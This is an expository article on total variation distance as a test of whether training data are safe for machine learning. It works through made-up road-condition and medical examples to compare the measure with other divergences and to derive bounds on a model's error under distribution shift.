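# Total variation distance as a test of whether data are safe for machine learning

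## The two data distributions and what makes data safe

Total variation distance measures how much two probability distributions differ. It is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event, and it ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. A machine learning model learns from one body of data and then works on another. If the distributions of the two differ too much, the model can do well on the first and fail on the second. The distance is therefore a possible test of whether a dataset is safe to use in cars, hospitals and other places where such failures injure people. Evaluating that test requires exact definitions of the two distributions and of what "safe" can mean for data.

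### How a model learns, and what a test measures

Most of the models discussed here are trained by supervised learning. Each training example pairs an input, x, with its correct answer, or label, y. For a system that watches the road, x might be a camera image and y the answer "pedestrian" or "no pedestrian". The model is a mathematical function f with many adjustable settings. A training program runs f on the examples, compares the outputs f(x) with the labels, changes the settings slightly to reduce the errors, and repeats this many times. Engineers then usually freeze the settings and give the model new inputs that have no labels, a stage called inference. Wrong answers at this stage can easily go unnoticed because nobody has the correct ones to compare them with.

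A model can learn only a statistical relation from its training data. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (Gruber, Schenk and colleagues, 2023) describes the target of learning as the probability of each outcome y given an input x, and notes that this distribution is typically unknown. The training data are only a sample, so two distributions matter. The training distribution P gives the probability of each pair of input x and outcome y in the data the model learns from. The deployment distribution Q gives the same probabilities for the data the model meets later.

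To measure how well a model does, engineers choose a loss: a number ℓ(f(x), y) that says how bad the output is on one example. The simplest loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. That loss is bounded, meaning that it has a known maximum. The squared error of a price forecast has none, because a forecast can be wrong by any amount. The average error of the model weights the loss on each kind of example by how often that kind occurs:

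R_P(f) = Σ P(x, y) · ℓ(f(x), y)

The sum runs over all possible pairs and becomes an integral when the inputs are continuous. Replacing P with Q gives R_Q(f), the average error in use, which affects the people around the system.

Engineers estimate the average error on examples held back from training. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual division into a training set, a development set for tuning the model, and a test set that must stay entirely separate from both. If the test examples are independent draws from P, their average loss approaches R_P(f) as the test set grows. This condition can easily fail, for example when consecutive frames of one video are split between the training and test sets. The model has then been trained on near-copies of test examples, so its test loss is too low.

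Even a flawless test set estimates the average error only under the distribution it came from. Suppose a pedestrian detector errs on 1% of daytime images and 10% of night images. If 5% of the collected images show night, the measured error is 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 10% = 1.45%. If the buyer's delivery vans do 40% of their driving at night, the average error becomes 0.60 × 1% + 0.40 × 10% = 4.6%, about three times the test result, although the model and its error rates by day and by night are unchanged. Testing on a million more images from the original collection would only estimate the 1.45% more precisely.

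P partly causes the high error at night. The US National Academies, in *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), note that statistical learning reaches a low overall error by trading performance on rare cases for better performance on common ones. The model is therefore likely to be weakest in a condition that was rare in training and becomes frequent in use.

### Three types of shift

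Any difference between P and Q is a distribution shift. The standard types come from splitting the probability of an example into two factors, which one can do in either order:

P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y | x) = P(y) · P(x | y)

Here P(y | x) is the probability of the answer y given the input x. The documentation of DataEval, a software toolkit for checking datasets, sets out the types and illustrates them with vehicle recognition in DataEval's *Distribution Shift*:

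- Covariate shift: the inputs change, so P(x) differs from Q(x), while the relation of inputs to correct answers stays the same. A model that learned from clear daytime images goes to work in heavy fog.
- Label shift: the frequency of each correct answer changes, so P(y) differs from Q(y), while the inputs that go with each answer stay the same. Targets made up half of the training images and are rare in the field.
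- Concept shift: the correct answer for the same input changes, so P(y | x) differs from Q(y | x). The labelling rules change, and an image that belonged in one class now belongs in another.

The types are more useful for choosing a remedy than for describing real events, which often mix all three. For example, fog changes the images, and if fewer people walk in fog, it also changes the share of pedestrians.

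The National Academies list three causes of distribution shift. The training data may omit some of the conditions the system is meant for. Engineers may have simulated the data, often because real examples of a dangerous situation are hard to collect. Or the mix of situations may change so that rare cases become common, as when a hospital that treats mostly veterans or rural patients adopts an imaging system trained at a university hospital.

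Medicine also has documented failures. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* (Challen, Denny and colleagues, 2019) describes a system that predicted sight-threatening eye disease from optical coherence tomography, a method of scanning the retina. The system worked well on scans from one make of machine but not on scans from another, so its developers had to add a step that converted the scans from each machine into a common form before diagnosis. This was essentially a covariate shift, because the machines produced different images of the same disease.

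The same article describes a slower failure in models that predict acute kidney injury. False positives rose as the incidence of the condition fell over the years. A drop in incidence can cause this even if the model does not change. Suppose a model flags 80% of the patients who will develop the injury and 10% of those who will not. Among 1,000 patients with 100 true cases, it raises 80 correct alarms and 90 false ones. With 50 true cases, it raises 40 correct alarms and 95 false ones. The share of alarms that are false rises from 53% to 70%, so the system would seem worse to doctors who act on its alarms.

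### Safety as a relation between data, model and use

The same retinal scans were good training data for one machine and poor training data for the other, so a definition of safe data has to take their use into account. Data are safe for a stated use if a model trained on them and applied in that use keeps harm within a stated limit. Safety therefore depends on the dataset, the model and the use, and changing any of them can raise harm above the limit.

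Safety engineers already judge data by the results of using them. *Data Safety Guidance* (2026), from the Safety-Critical Systems Club, a professional network, says in its foreword that strictly speaking "data can neither cause nor prevent harm". Harm arises when a system uses mistaken data or uses data inappropriately, as when ships ran aground or patients received more radiation than planned. Whether data have lost a needed property also depends on the intended use, since data that are timely for one purpose may be stale for another. Similarly, guidance from the University of York requires training data to be sufficient for the trained algorithm to satisfy the defined safety requirements, and to cover the operating scenarios in the defined environment.

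The model belongs in the definition because models trained on the same dataset can rely on different features. The National Academies mention a system for telling bears from dogs that turned out to use snow in the background as evidence for a bear. Another model might have learned the shape of the animals from the same pictures. The first model is dangerous where bears appear on grass, but comparing the datasets alone cannot distinguish it from the second.

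We can infer little about harm from a bound on average error unless the loss gives more weight to more harmful mistakes. A loss that counts every mistake as 1 treats a missed cancer and a needless biopsy alike. Challen and colleagues describe how dermatologists tend to call an ambiguous mole malignant, which lowers their measured accuracy but makes them safer. A loss can reflect this by giving a missed cancer more weight than a needless biopsy.

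No standard sets the limit. The international specification for artificial intelligence in cars is ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024). Its introduction says that applications vary too widely, and the technology changes too fast, for detailed requirements that would ensure an acceptably low residual risk. Each project must instead build its own argument, with evidence, that its system is safe enough.

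Whether data are safe in this sense has little to do with whether they are secret. A hospital can train a dangerous model on encrypted records that few people may read, and a public dataset can be safe for a given use. Guidance documents treat safety and secrecy separately, though sometimes in the same list. Only two of the 24 data properties in the Safety-Critical Systems Club's current table concern limits on who may receive or see the data. The *Data Quality Management Guidebook* (2026) from Japan's AI Safety Institute lists privacy protection, security and data quality as separate items among ten perspectives for evaluating AI safety.

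### The properties that standards name

Even if safety depends on the model and the use, some properties can be checked in the data, and standards bodies publish lists of them. *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and colleagues, 2025) collects the lists from three documents: ISO/PAS 8800; version 3.6 of the Data Safety Guidance, which the Safety-Critical Systems Club issued in 2024, two years before the current version; and Part 1 of ISO/IEC 5259, an international series on data quality for machine learning.

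| Document | Data properties |
|---|---|
| ISO/PAS 8800:2024 | Accuracy, completeness, correctness or fidelity, independence of datasets, integrity, representativeness, temporality, traceability, verifiability |
| Data Safety Guidance v3.6 | Integrity, completeness, accuracy, timeliness or temporality, verifiability, fidelity or representation, lifetime, confidentiality, availability |
| ISO/IEC 5259-1 | Portability, understandability, auditability |

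The series covers more than the short third row shows. Part 1 deals mainly with terms and concepts. The measures are in Part 2, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Data quality for analytics and machine learning (ML)* (2024), which covers 23 characteristics, including representativeness.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues argue that representativeness is the only one of these properties that concerns the relation between a dataset's distribution and the world. The lists support this, though some cases are close. One checks accuracy by comparing each record with the truth, and integrity by comparing it with the original. Traceability concerns documented origins, and temporality concerns dates. Fidelity, as the Safety-Critical Systems Club uses the word, means how well data map to the real-world thing they model, so it too compares a record with its object.

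Completeness comes closer, but it mainly concerns whether each relevant condition appears at all, or often enough to learn from. Abbaspour and colleagues give the example of a dataset without night scenes for a car that will drive at night. The invented pedestrian data above, with 5% night images, could pass such a check and still differ widely from the conditions in which the delivery vans drive. Independence requires that no information leak between two datasets, usually the training and test sets, but independent datasets can come from the same distribution or from very different ones.

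Part 2 of ISO/IEC 5259 adds balance, diversity and similarity. Reis, Henle and colleagues (2026), in *From Big Data to Fast Data*, explain these as descriptions of a single dataset: balance is how evenly its categories occur, diversity is how much its samples vary, and similarity is how closely they resemble one another. None of the three compares two distributions. Balance can also work against representativeness. Developers often train on equal numbers of sick and healthy patients because many models learn best that way. This deliberately introduces a label shift, and Challen and colleagues warn that, without a correction, the resulting system will tend to over-diagnose the rare disease.

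ISO/PAS 8800, as quoted by Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, defines representative data as free from biases and having a distribution that "corresponds to the information in the environment". The specification also names three things that limit a dataset's suitability, which Reis and colleagues summarise as ageing, reuse and bias. Each can make P and Q differ. Data age when traffic changes after the recording, for example when new types of vehicle appear on the road. Reused data may not match a new car that carries its sensors in different positions. Data are biased when the collection missed rare events.

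The word "environment" in the definition does not specify which conditions the data should match. Road-vehicle engineers distinguish two sets of conditions. The operational design domain (ODD) is the set in which a system is designed to work safely, such as motorways by day in dry weather. The target operational domain (TOD) is the set of real conditions that the system may meet in use, and it is often broader than the ODD. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues compare a dataset only with conditions that belong to both sets.

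This choice settles what Q is for a vehicle, but it assumes that the system stays inside its ODD. The National Academies point out that a car may have to judge from its own cameras whether there is fog or rain, using a learned component that makes errors. Some driving outside the ODD will therefore happen, and the comparison will not count it. A list of permitted conditions, such as "motorways by day", also lacks frequencies, for example how much of the driving takes place in heavy traffic. Without them, there is no distribution to compare with.

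An engineer needs the correct value for each record to check whether a dataset is accurate, but according to *Data Quality Assessment* (2024), summary statistics or the distributions of the attributes are often enough to check whether it is representative. For a road vehicle, weather services and traffic counts could supply some of these, although separate figures for rain and darkness do not show how often it rains at night. With probabilities for both the dataset and the domain, the engineer can express how much the two differ as a number. Total variation distance is one of two measures that Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues use for this.

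## How total variation distance compares two distributions

Suppose a car maker trains a model to recognise hazards in road images, and its engineers sort every image into one of four conditions. The table gives made-up frequencies for the training distribution P and the deployment distribution Q.

| Condition | Training, P | Deployment, Q | Change, Q − P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 0.60 | 0.45 | −0.15 |
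| Clear night | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Wet day | 0.10 | 0.15 | +0.05 |
| Wet night | 0.05 | 0.15 | +0.10 |

In use, the cars encounter fewer clear days and more wet roads, especially at night. The total variation distance between P and Q is 0.15. The distance has several equivalent definitions, and each gives a different way to interpret that number.

### Four definitions of the same number

In probability theory, an event is any set of outcomes. "Night", for example, is the event that contains clear night and wet night. The definition given earlier, the largest gap in probability, has this formula:

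TV(P, Q) = max |P(A) − Q(A)|, over all events A

Night images make up 30% of the training data and 40% of the images in use, a gap of 0.10. Wet roads make up 15% and 30%, a gap of 0.15. None of the 16 events that the four conditions allow has a larger gap, because "wet road" contains exactly the conditions that are more frequent in use than in training. Removing wet days from it would cut the gap by 0.05, and adding clear days would cut it by 0.15. Adding clear nights would change nothing, because they are equally frequent in both. Younes (2025) proves in *Introduction to Machine Learning* that, for any two distributions, the set of all outcomes more probable under one than the other always attains the maximum gap.

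This argument leads to a formula that needs no search over events. Each distribution adds up to 1, so the gains in some conditions must equal the losses in others. Here the wet conditions gain 0.05 + 0.10 = 0.15, and clear days lose 0.15. Adding up the changes without their signs counts the same 0.15 twice, so the formula halves the sum:

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)| = ½ (0.15 + 0 + 0.05 + 0.10) = 0.15

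For a continuous quantity such as brightness, the sum becomes an integral of the gap between two density curves. If brightness follows a bell curve in training and the same curve shifts by one standard deviation in use, the distance is about 0.38. Gibbs and Su (2002) point out in *On choosing and bounding probability metrics* that some authors leave out the factor of ½, which makes their distances run from 0 to 2. Anyone who borrows a threshold from another paper should therefore check which version it uses.

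The distance is also the smallest possible share of mismatched pairs when cases from one distribution are paired one to one with cases from the other. Pairing 100 training images with 100 deployment images in the proportions of the table, and matching conditions wherever possible, gives 85 matching pairs: 45 of clear days, 25 of clear nights, 10 of wet days and 5 of wet nights. The remaining 15 training images all show clear days, while the remaining deployment images show 5 wet days and 10 wet nights, so none of them match. No other pairing gives more matches, because a condition cannot have more matching pairs than the smaller of its two counts.

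Mathematicians call such a pairing a coupling. Valiant and Wootters (2025), in *Mixing Times, Strong Stationary Times, and Coupling*, prove the general result that the share of matching pairs in the best coupling is Σ min(P(x), Q(x)), which equals 1 − TV. Pairing at random here would leave 64.5% of the pairs different, far more than the best coupling does. The best coupling also gives the fewest images the engineers would have to replace for the training set to have the same mix as deployment. Here that is 15 of every 100, with wet-road images replacing clear-day ones.

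A guessing game produces the number once more. A referee tosses a fair coin to choose between the two sources, draws one image from the chosen source and shows it to a player who knows both distributions. The player picks an event A in advance and guesses "deployment" whenever the image belongs to A. The probability of a correct guess is

½ Q(A) + ½ (1 − P(A)) = ½ + ½ (Q(A) − P(A))

The best A is therefore the event with the largest gap, which gives an accuracy of (1 + TV)/2. In the example, the player guesses "deployment" for every wet road and is right 57.5% of the time, compared with 50% for someone who cannot see the image. *XOR-Functions and Beyond in the Random Query Model* (2026), a paper on computational complexity, uses total variation distance because it limits how well any procedure can tell the two sources apart from one sample.

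The player's 57.5% accuracy is for a single image, and the shift is easier to detect with more. If the referee drew 100 images from the same source, the player could count the wet roads, expecting about 15 from training or about 30 from deployment, and would name the source correctly more than 95% of the time. One way to estimate the distance is to use a trained classifier as the player.

### Properties of the distance

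Total variation distance is a metric, which means that it behaves like a distance on a map. It is 0 only if the two distributions are identical, it is the same in both directions, and a detour is never shorter than the direct route:

TV(P, Q) ≤ TV(P, R) + TV(R, Q), for any third distribution R

Engineers can use the triangle inequality to limit how far the newest data can be from the oldest without comparing them directly, by adding up the distances between successive datasets. If the distance between the training images and last year's traffic is 0.05, and the distance between last year's traffic and this year's is 0.10, then the distance between the training images and this year's traffic is at most 0.15.

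Total variation distance reaches its maximum of 1 when two distributions do not overlap, and moving them further apart does not increase it. This fixed scale makes it easier to set a limit in advance, but two datasets at distance 1 from the deployment distribution may differ greatly in usefulness.

The distance is the largest gap in probability over all events, so no event's probability can change by more than that. Markatou and Chen (2018), in *Non-Quadratic Distances in Model Assessment*, describe it as the worst error in probability from using one distribution in place of the other. An engineer who knows only that wet nights make up 5% of the training images and that the distance is 0.15 can conclude that they make up at most 20% of the images in use. The true figure in the example is 15%, which is three times as frequent as in training. The ratio can be this large when the distance is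 small because the distance limits the difference between two probabilities but puts little limit on their ratio. Younes extends the limit to the average of any quantity between 0 and 1, which gives a bound on a model's errors.

Replacing a random part of the training set with data from deployment reduces the distance in proportion to the share replaced. If the engineers replace a random third of the training images with images drawn from Q, the distance falls by a third, from 0.15 to 0.10. If they instead choose the replacements condition by condition, as in the pairing above, replacing 15% of the images is enough to bring the distance to 0, but this only works for conditions they have thought to record.

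### Why shared processing cannot increase the distance

Software usually crops images, rounds measurements or extracts features before data reach a model. Applying the same processing to two datasets can reduce the distance between them but cannot increase it. *Testing Unate Distributions* (2026) states this rule, called the data processing inequality, for any algorithm, including randomized ones.

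Suppose the software keeps only whether an image shows day or night. The training distribution becomes 70% day and 30% night, and the deployment distribution becomes 60% day and 40% night. The distance falls from 0.15 to 0.10 because the software no longer separates wet roads from clear ones, and most of the difference was between those two groups. If the software keeps only whether the road is wet, the distance stays at 0.15. If it relies on a wetness detector that is right 80% of the time on both wet and clear roads, it reports a wet road for 29% of the training images and 38% of the deployment images, so the distance drops to 0.09.

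The guessing game explains why processing images cannot increase the distance. A player who sees the original image could run the software and guess from its output, so the player can guess at least as accurately before processing as after it. The best possible accuracy determines the distance. If the processing is reversible, the player can also undo it, so the distance stays the same. Markatou and Chen prove this for one-to-one transformations, such as converting temperatures from Celsius to Fahrenheit.

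A distance measured on a summary of the data is only a lower limit on the distance between the data themselves. The four road conditions summarize the images, so the distance between the two distributions of images is at least 0.15, and it could be close to 1 if, for example, the new cars carry a different camera. Similarly, the distance between inputs alone is a lower limit on the distance between pairs of inputs and correct answers.

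The distance between pairs is easy to find in two of the three standard types of shift. Under pure covariate shift, the correct answer depends on the input in the same way in both distributions. Attaching the answer to the input therefore processes both distributions identically, which cannot increase the distance, and neither can removing it. So the distance between pairs equals the distance between inputs. Under pure label shift, the same reasoning shows that the distance between pairs equals the distance between the answer frequencies. In the kidney-injury example above, where the incidence fell from 10% to 5%, the distance is 0.05, however complicated the patient records are. Concept shift allows no such shortcut, because the inputs can have identical distributions while the answers change.

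The inequality requires both distributions to be processed in the same way. If the engineers compress only the training images, and the compression leaves traces that no deployment image has, the distance can rise to 1 even though both sets show the same roads. Rounding can have the same effect. Markatou and Chen call it a fundamental problem that the distance between a discrete and a continuous distribution is always 1. If the training records give temperatures in whole degrees and a new sensor reports them on a continuous scale, the event "the temperature is a whole number" has probability 1 in training and 0 in use, so the player wins every time without learning anything about the weather. Any finite dataset is also discrete, so comparing it directly with a continuous distribution always gives 1, and estimating the distance requires more than this direct comparison.

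### Kullback–Leibler and Jensen–Shannon divergence

Papers on machine learning often compare distributions with measures other than total variation distance. Some of these also depend only on the density ratio Q(x)/P(x), which is how many times more likely an example is in deployment than in training. In the running example, the ratio is 0.75 for clear days, 1 for clear nights, 1.5 for wet days and 3 for wet nights. Total variation distance is half the average absolute difference between this ratio and 1, with each condition weighted by its frequency in training.

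Kullback–Leibler divergence, also known as relative entropy, averages the logarithm of the ratio over the deployment distribution:

KL(Q‖P) = Σ Q(x) log(Q(x)/P(x))

With natural logarithms, the example gives 0.096. Swapping the two distributions gives 0.077, so the divergence is not symmetric, and it does not satisfy the triangle inequality either. Pinsker's inequality connects it with total variation distance:

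TV(P, Q) ≤ √(½ KL(Q‖P))

The inequality holds for the divergence in either direction, so one can use the smaller value. Here it gives a limit of √(0.077/2), or about 0.196, compared with the true distance of 0.15. The limit is useless for large shifts, since it reaches 1 when the divergence reaches 2. The Bretagnolle–Huber inequality, TV ≤ √(1 − e^(−KL)), gives a limit below 1 whenever the divergence is finite.

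No inequality of this kind holds in the other direction, because the divergence can be infinite even when the total variation distance is tiny. Suppose that one deployment image in a thousand shows snow, the training data contain no snow, and the other conditions keep their relative proportions. The total variation distance is 0.001. But the ratio for snow has a zero in its denominator, so KL(Q‖P) is infinite, as it would be if half of the deployment images showed snow.

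Total variation distance is symmetric, and whether this is a defect depends on the purpose. A model is generally at more risk from a condition missing from its training data than from one that appears only there, but total variation distance cannot distinguish the two cases. If snow makes up 10% of one dataset and is absent from the other, and the remaining conditions have the same proportions, the distance is 0.10 regardless of which dataset is used for training. The divergence KL(Q‖P), where Q is the deployment distribution and P is the training distribution, is infinite when only the deployment data contain snow and about 0.105 when only the training data do. This makes KL divergence a useful warning about unseen conditions, but a threshold on it would reject almost any real dataset, since almost every deployment contains something new.

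Total variation distance and Kullback–Leibler divergence can also disagree when both are finite. Gibbs and Su compare two distributions with an even distribution over ten outcomes. The first gives 0.6 to one outcome and 0.1 to each of four others, and the second gives 0.2 to each of five outcomes. Both are at a total variation distance of 0.5 from the even distribution, but their Kullback–Leibler divergences from it are 1.075 and 0.693. Total variation distance depends only on the total probability moved, while the divergence is larger if the excess is concentrated on one outcome. This can matter for safety because a sixfold increase in one difficult condition may be worse than a doubling of five.

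Jensen–Shannon divergence avoids infinite values by comparing each distribution with their average, M = ½ (P + Q):

JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M)

M gives some probability to everything that either distribution contains, so no ratio has a zero denominator. Jensen–Shannon divergence is symmetric and reaches its maximum of log 2, about 0.693, when the two distributions do not overlap. Younes leaves out the factors of ½, which doubles every value. In the running example, the divergence with those factors included is 0.021. Applying Pinsker's inequality to each half gives TV ≤ √(2 JS), here about 0.205. In the guessing game, Jensen–Shannon divergence is the average amount of information that one image carries about its source, and total variation distance measures how much that information can improve a single guess.

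### Wasserstein distance and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic

Unlike the measures so far, Wasserstein distance depends on how similar two outcomes are. If one distribution is a pile of soil and the other is the shape the pile should take, Wasserstein distance is the least work needed to reshape the pile, where work is the amount of soil moved times the distance it moves. Calculating it therefore requires first choosing how far apart any two outcomes are. Mémoli, Vose and Williamson (2024) note in *Geometry and Stability of Supervised Learning Problems* that if all different outcomes are one unit apart, Wasserstein distance equals total variation distance.

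In the running example this gives 0.15 again. But an engineer might reasonably say that a wet night is two units from a clear day, because both the weather and the light differ, and a wet day is one unit away. Moving 0.05 of the probability by one unit and 0.10 by two then gives a total of 0.25. Units are easy to choose for temperatures but much harder to choose for images, where two pictures of the same street can differ in every pixel.

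The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic applies to a single numerical quantity. It is the largest gap, over all thresholds, between the two distributions' shares of values at or below the same threshold. *Fundamentals of Stein's method* (2011), a survey of techniques for comparing distributions, describes this statistic, total variation distance and Wasserstein distance as the largest difference between the averages of some function under the two distributions. The three measures differ only in which functions they permit. Total variation distance permits the indicator of any event, a function that is 1 inside the event and 0 outside it. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic permits only indicators of events of the form "at most t", so it can never exceed total variation distance. Wasserstein distance permits any function that changes by no more than one unit per unit of distance.

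Events of the form "at most t" require an order, which road conditions do not have, so the statistic depends on how the engineers number the four conditions. It is 0.15 if they follow the table's order and 0.10 if they use the order wet day, clear day, wet night, clear night.

A small example with temperatures shows how much the choice of measure can matter. Suppose the training images were taken at 0, 2, 4 and so on up to 18 degrees, with 10% at each temperature. In a "one-degree shift", every image in use was taken on a day one degree warmer, at 1, 3, 5 and so on up to 19 degrees. In a "summer shift", images at 18 degrees replace half of those at 0, 2, 4 and 6 degrees, which raises the share at 18 degrees from 10% to 30%.

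| Measure | One-degree shift | Summer shift | Larger for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation distance | 1 | 0.20 | One-degree shift |
| Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(Q‖P) | Infinite | 0.19 | One-degree shift |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | 0.69 | 0.04 | One-degree shift |
| Wasserstein distance | 1 degree | 3 degrees | Summer shift |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic | 0.10 | 0.20 | Summer shift |

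The one-degree shift leaves no temperature in common with the training data, so the measures based on ratios all take their highest possible values. Total variation distance is also large, even though one degree is unlikely to cause problems for a camera, because it ignores how similar two examples are. The result also depends on how finely the engineers record the temperature. If they round all readings down to an even number of degrees, total variation distance for the one-degree shift drops from 1 to 0, while the distance for the summer shift stays at 0.20.

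*Wasserstein GAN* (2017), which proposed Wasserstein distance for training image generators, describes the same effect with two distributions, each spread evenly along one of two parallel line segments. As the segments move together, the Wasserstein distance shrinks to 0, but total variation distance remains at 1 until they coincide. A similar effect can occur when the distributions overlap. *Quantitative bounds for Markov chain convergence* (2011) gives the example of a density on the interval from 0 to 1 that rises and falls in waves around a constant level. As the waves get finer, its Wasserstein distance from the uniform distribution goes to 0, while its total variation distance stays at 1/π, or about 0.32.

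Total variation distance can also be smaller than Wasserstein distance. Gibbs and Su show that, on a bounded scale, Wasserstein distance is at most total variation distance times the largest distance between any two outcomes. On an unbounded scale there is no such limit. They cite an example in which all the probability starts at 0 and a share of 1/n then moves to the value n. Total variation distance is 1/n, which approaches 0 as n grows, but Wasserstein distance and the change in the mean are always 1. If a faulty thermometer adds 1,000 degrees to one reading in a thousand, total variation distance is at most 0.001, while the average temperature rises by one degree. Keeping averages of an unbounded quantity close therefore requires a limit on something other than total variation distance.

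## What a small distance guarantees about a model's errors

If the total variation distance between training and deployment data is small, a model's average loss cannot differ much between the two. This guarantee covers only the average. It also requires the distance to be measured on inputs paired with their correct answers, but deployed systems usually record only the inputs.

### The bounded-loss inequality

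The table gives a made-up error rate for each of the four road conditions. The last column shows each error rate multiplied by the change in how often the condition occurs.

| Condition | Error rate | Training, P | Deployment, Q | Effect on average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 1% | 0.60 | 0.45 | −0.15 points |
| Clear night | 2% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Wet day | 5% | 0.10 | 0.15 | +0.25 points |
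| Wet night | 20% | 0.05 | 0.15 | +2.00 points |

The average error is 2.6% under the training distribution and 4.7% under the deployment distribution. The rise of 2.1 percentage points is the sum of the last column, and nearly all of it comes from wet nights. In symbols, with ℓ(x) for the average loss in condition x:

R_Q(f) − R_P(f) = Σ (Q(x) − P(x)) · ℓ(x)

Suppose that every loss lies between 0 and M. The conditions that become more frequent gain a total probability of exactly TV(P, Q), and none of them has a loss above M, so they raise the sum by at most M · TV(P, Q). The conditions that become rarer cannot raise it at all, because their losses are never negative. Exchanging P and Q limits a fall in the same way. The result is the bounded-loss inequality:

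|R_Q(f) − R_P(f)| ≤ M · TV(P, Q)

An error rate cannot exceed 100%, so M is 100 points here and the inequality allows the error rate to change by up to 15 points. It guarantees only that the error rate in use is at most 17.6%.

The argument wastes information, because it treats the clear days that disappear as if the model never made mistakes on them. In fact, the conditions that become rarer take at least the smallest loss away with them. Subtracting this gives a sharper form, which Younes proves for any bounded quantity:

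|R_Q(f) − R_P(f)| ≤ (largest loss − smallest loss) · TV(P, Q)

In the example, this is (20% − 1%) × 0.15 = 2.85 points, so the error in use is at most 5.45%. It would reach that limit if all 0.15 of the probability moved from clear days to wet nights. A third of it moved to wet days instead, where the error rate is 15 points lower than on wet nights, so the error in use is 0.75 points below the limit. Younes also shows that no smaller factor would work for every pair of distributions.

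Both limits assume that the error rate within each condition is the same in training and in use. The distance of 0.15 compares only the mix of conditions, but the images within a condition may also differ. If the rain is heavier where the cars are sold and the error on wet nights there is 30%, the average error becomes 6.2%. This rise of 3.6 points from the training figure exceeds the sharper limit. If a new camera raised the error to 50% in every condition, the rise would be 47.4 points and would exceed even the cruder limit.

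Engineers can drop the assumption by using the distance between the distributions of images and answers themselves. The sharper form then gives no advantage, because a single answer is either right or wrong, so the losses span the full range from 0 to 1. Engineers can therefore choose between a fairly tight bound that assumes the conditions capture everything relevant and a loose bound that doesn't need that assumption.

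The tight bound also requires a good estimate of the highest error rate, which is often the rate for a rare condition. Of 1,000 test images from the training distribution, only about 50 would show wet nights. If the model gets 10 of these wrong, its true error rate on wet nights could plausibly be from 11% to 33%, and a rate of 33% would raise the limit from 2.85 to 4.8 points.

Giving more weight to harmful mistakes also loosens the bound. If a missed hazard counts 50 times as much as a false alarm, M is 50, and a distance of 0.15 allows the average harm per image to rise by as much as the harm of 7.5 false alarms. The bound does not apply to unbounded losses, and because it limits an average, it may be uninformative about rare harms.

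Solving the inequality for the distance gives an acceptance threshold for a dataset. The inequality also gives a lower bound, because the distance must be at least the change in average loss divided by M. If engineers label a sample of deployment images by hand and find an error rate of 30% instead of 2.6%, then, sampling error aside, the distributions of images and answers differ by at least 0.27, even if the mix of road conditions has barely changed.

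Lee, Yoon and Kang (2026), in *SPOT*, apply this reasoning to programs that generate images from written prompts. They score each image from 0 to 1, with higher scores for less safe images. To lower the average score for a prompt from 0.5 to 0.1, any safeguard must change the distribution of images for that prompt by at least 0.4. On one set of prompts, their safeguard lowered the average score for inappropriate content from 0.51 to 0.04, so it must have changed the distributions by at least 0.47 on average. The safeguard rewrites only the prompts it classifies as risky, because harmless prompts need no such change.

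### Separating changes in inputs from changes in answers

The distance between pairs of inputs and answers can come from either part of the pair. Venkatesh, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Credal Learning*, separate the two with an intermediate distribution, which combines the deployment inputs with the training rule for answers. Going from training to this intermediate distribution changes only the inputs, so the distance is TV(P_X, Q_X), where P_X and Q_X are the distributions of inputs alone. Going from there to deployment changes only the answers. For each input, one can measure the distance between the old and new probabilities of the answers, and the average of these distances over the deployment inputs is the distance for the whole step. The triangle inequality then gives

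TV(P, Q) ≤ TV(P_X, Q_X) + average over x from Q_X of TV(P(y | x), Q(y | x))

The answers could also change first and the inputs second, and the average would then be taken over the training inputs. Both sums are valid limits, so the smaller one applies.

Suppose the car maker decides that deep puddles count as hazards, which changes the correct answer for one in ten wet-road images, both by day and by night. If the images within each condition look the same as before, the input part is 0.15. The answer part is 0.1 × 0.30 = 0.03 over the deployment inputs and 0.1 × 0.15 = 0.015 over the training inputs. Using the smaller value, the distance between pairs is at most 0.15 + 0.015 = 0.165, which is also its exact value here. If the model gives the old correct answer for all the affected images, its error in use rises from 4.7% to 7.7%, because these images make up 3% of the deployment data.

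The answer part depends on which inputs occur. Here it is twice as large in deployment as in training because wet roads are twice as common. Venkatesh and colleagues call this a gating effect and simulate it with two annotators, one who places the boundary between two classes at −1 on a scale and one who places it at +1. They move a bell curve of inputs along the scale in equal steps. The input distance for each step is about 0.38, but the distance between pairs rises sharply when the curve reaches the range where the annotators disagree. A modest covariate shift can therefore expose a disagreement about the answers that hardly mattered in the training data.

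Unlabelled deployment data can reveal only the input part. In the puddle example, the cars record the same images whether or not the labelling rule has changed. Any statistic of those images has the same distribution in both cases, so a monitor reports 0.15 whether the model's error is 4.7% or 7.7%. If the mix of conditions had not changed, the monitor would report 0 in both cases.

*Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) confirmed this by simulating pure concept shift in two kinds of automated risk decision. Every label-free indicator showed exactly zero change. A 2025 thesis, *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions*, concludes that nobody can accurately estimate a model's loss of performance from unlabelled data without further assumptions.

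Collecting more unlabelled data does not help. Han, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, prove this for classifiers that return a set of plausible answers instead of a single one. The classifier includes an answer if its score passes a threshold, and engineers set a threshold for each class so that the set contains the correct answer in, say, 90% of that class's cases. Han and colleagues construct two deployment distributions with identical inputs. In one, the classifier gives a certain class a good score on every input that belongs to it. In the other, some inputs that belong to the class get a bad score for it, so the class needs a more lenient threshold.

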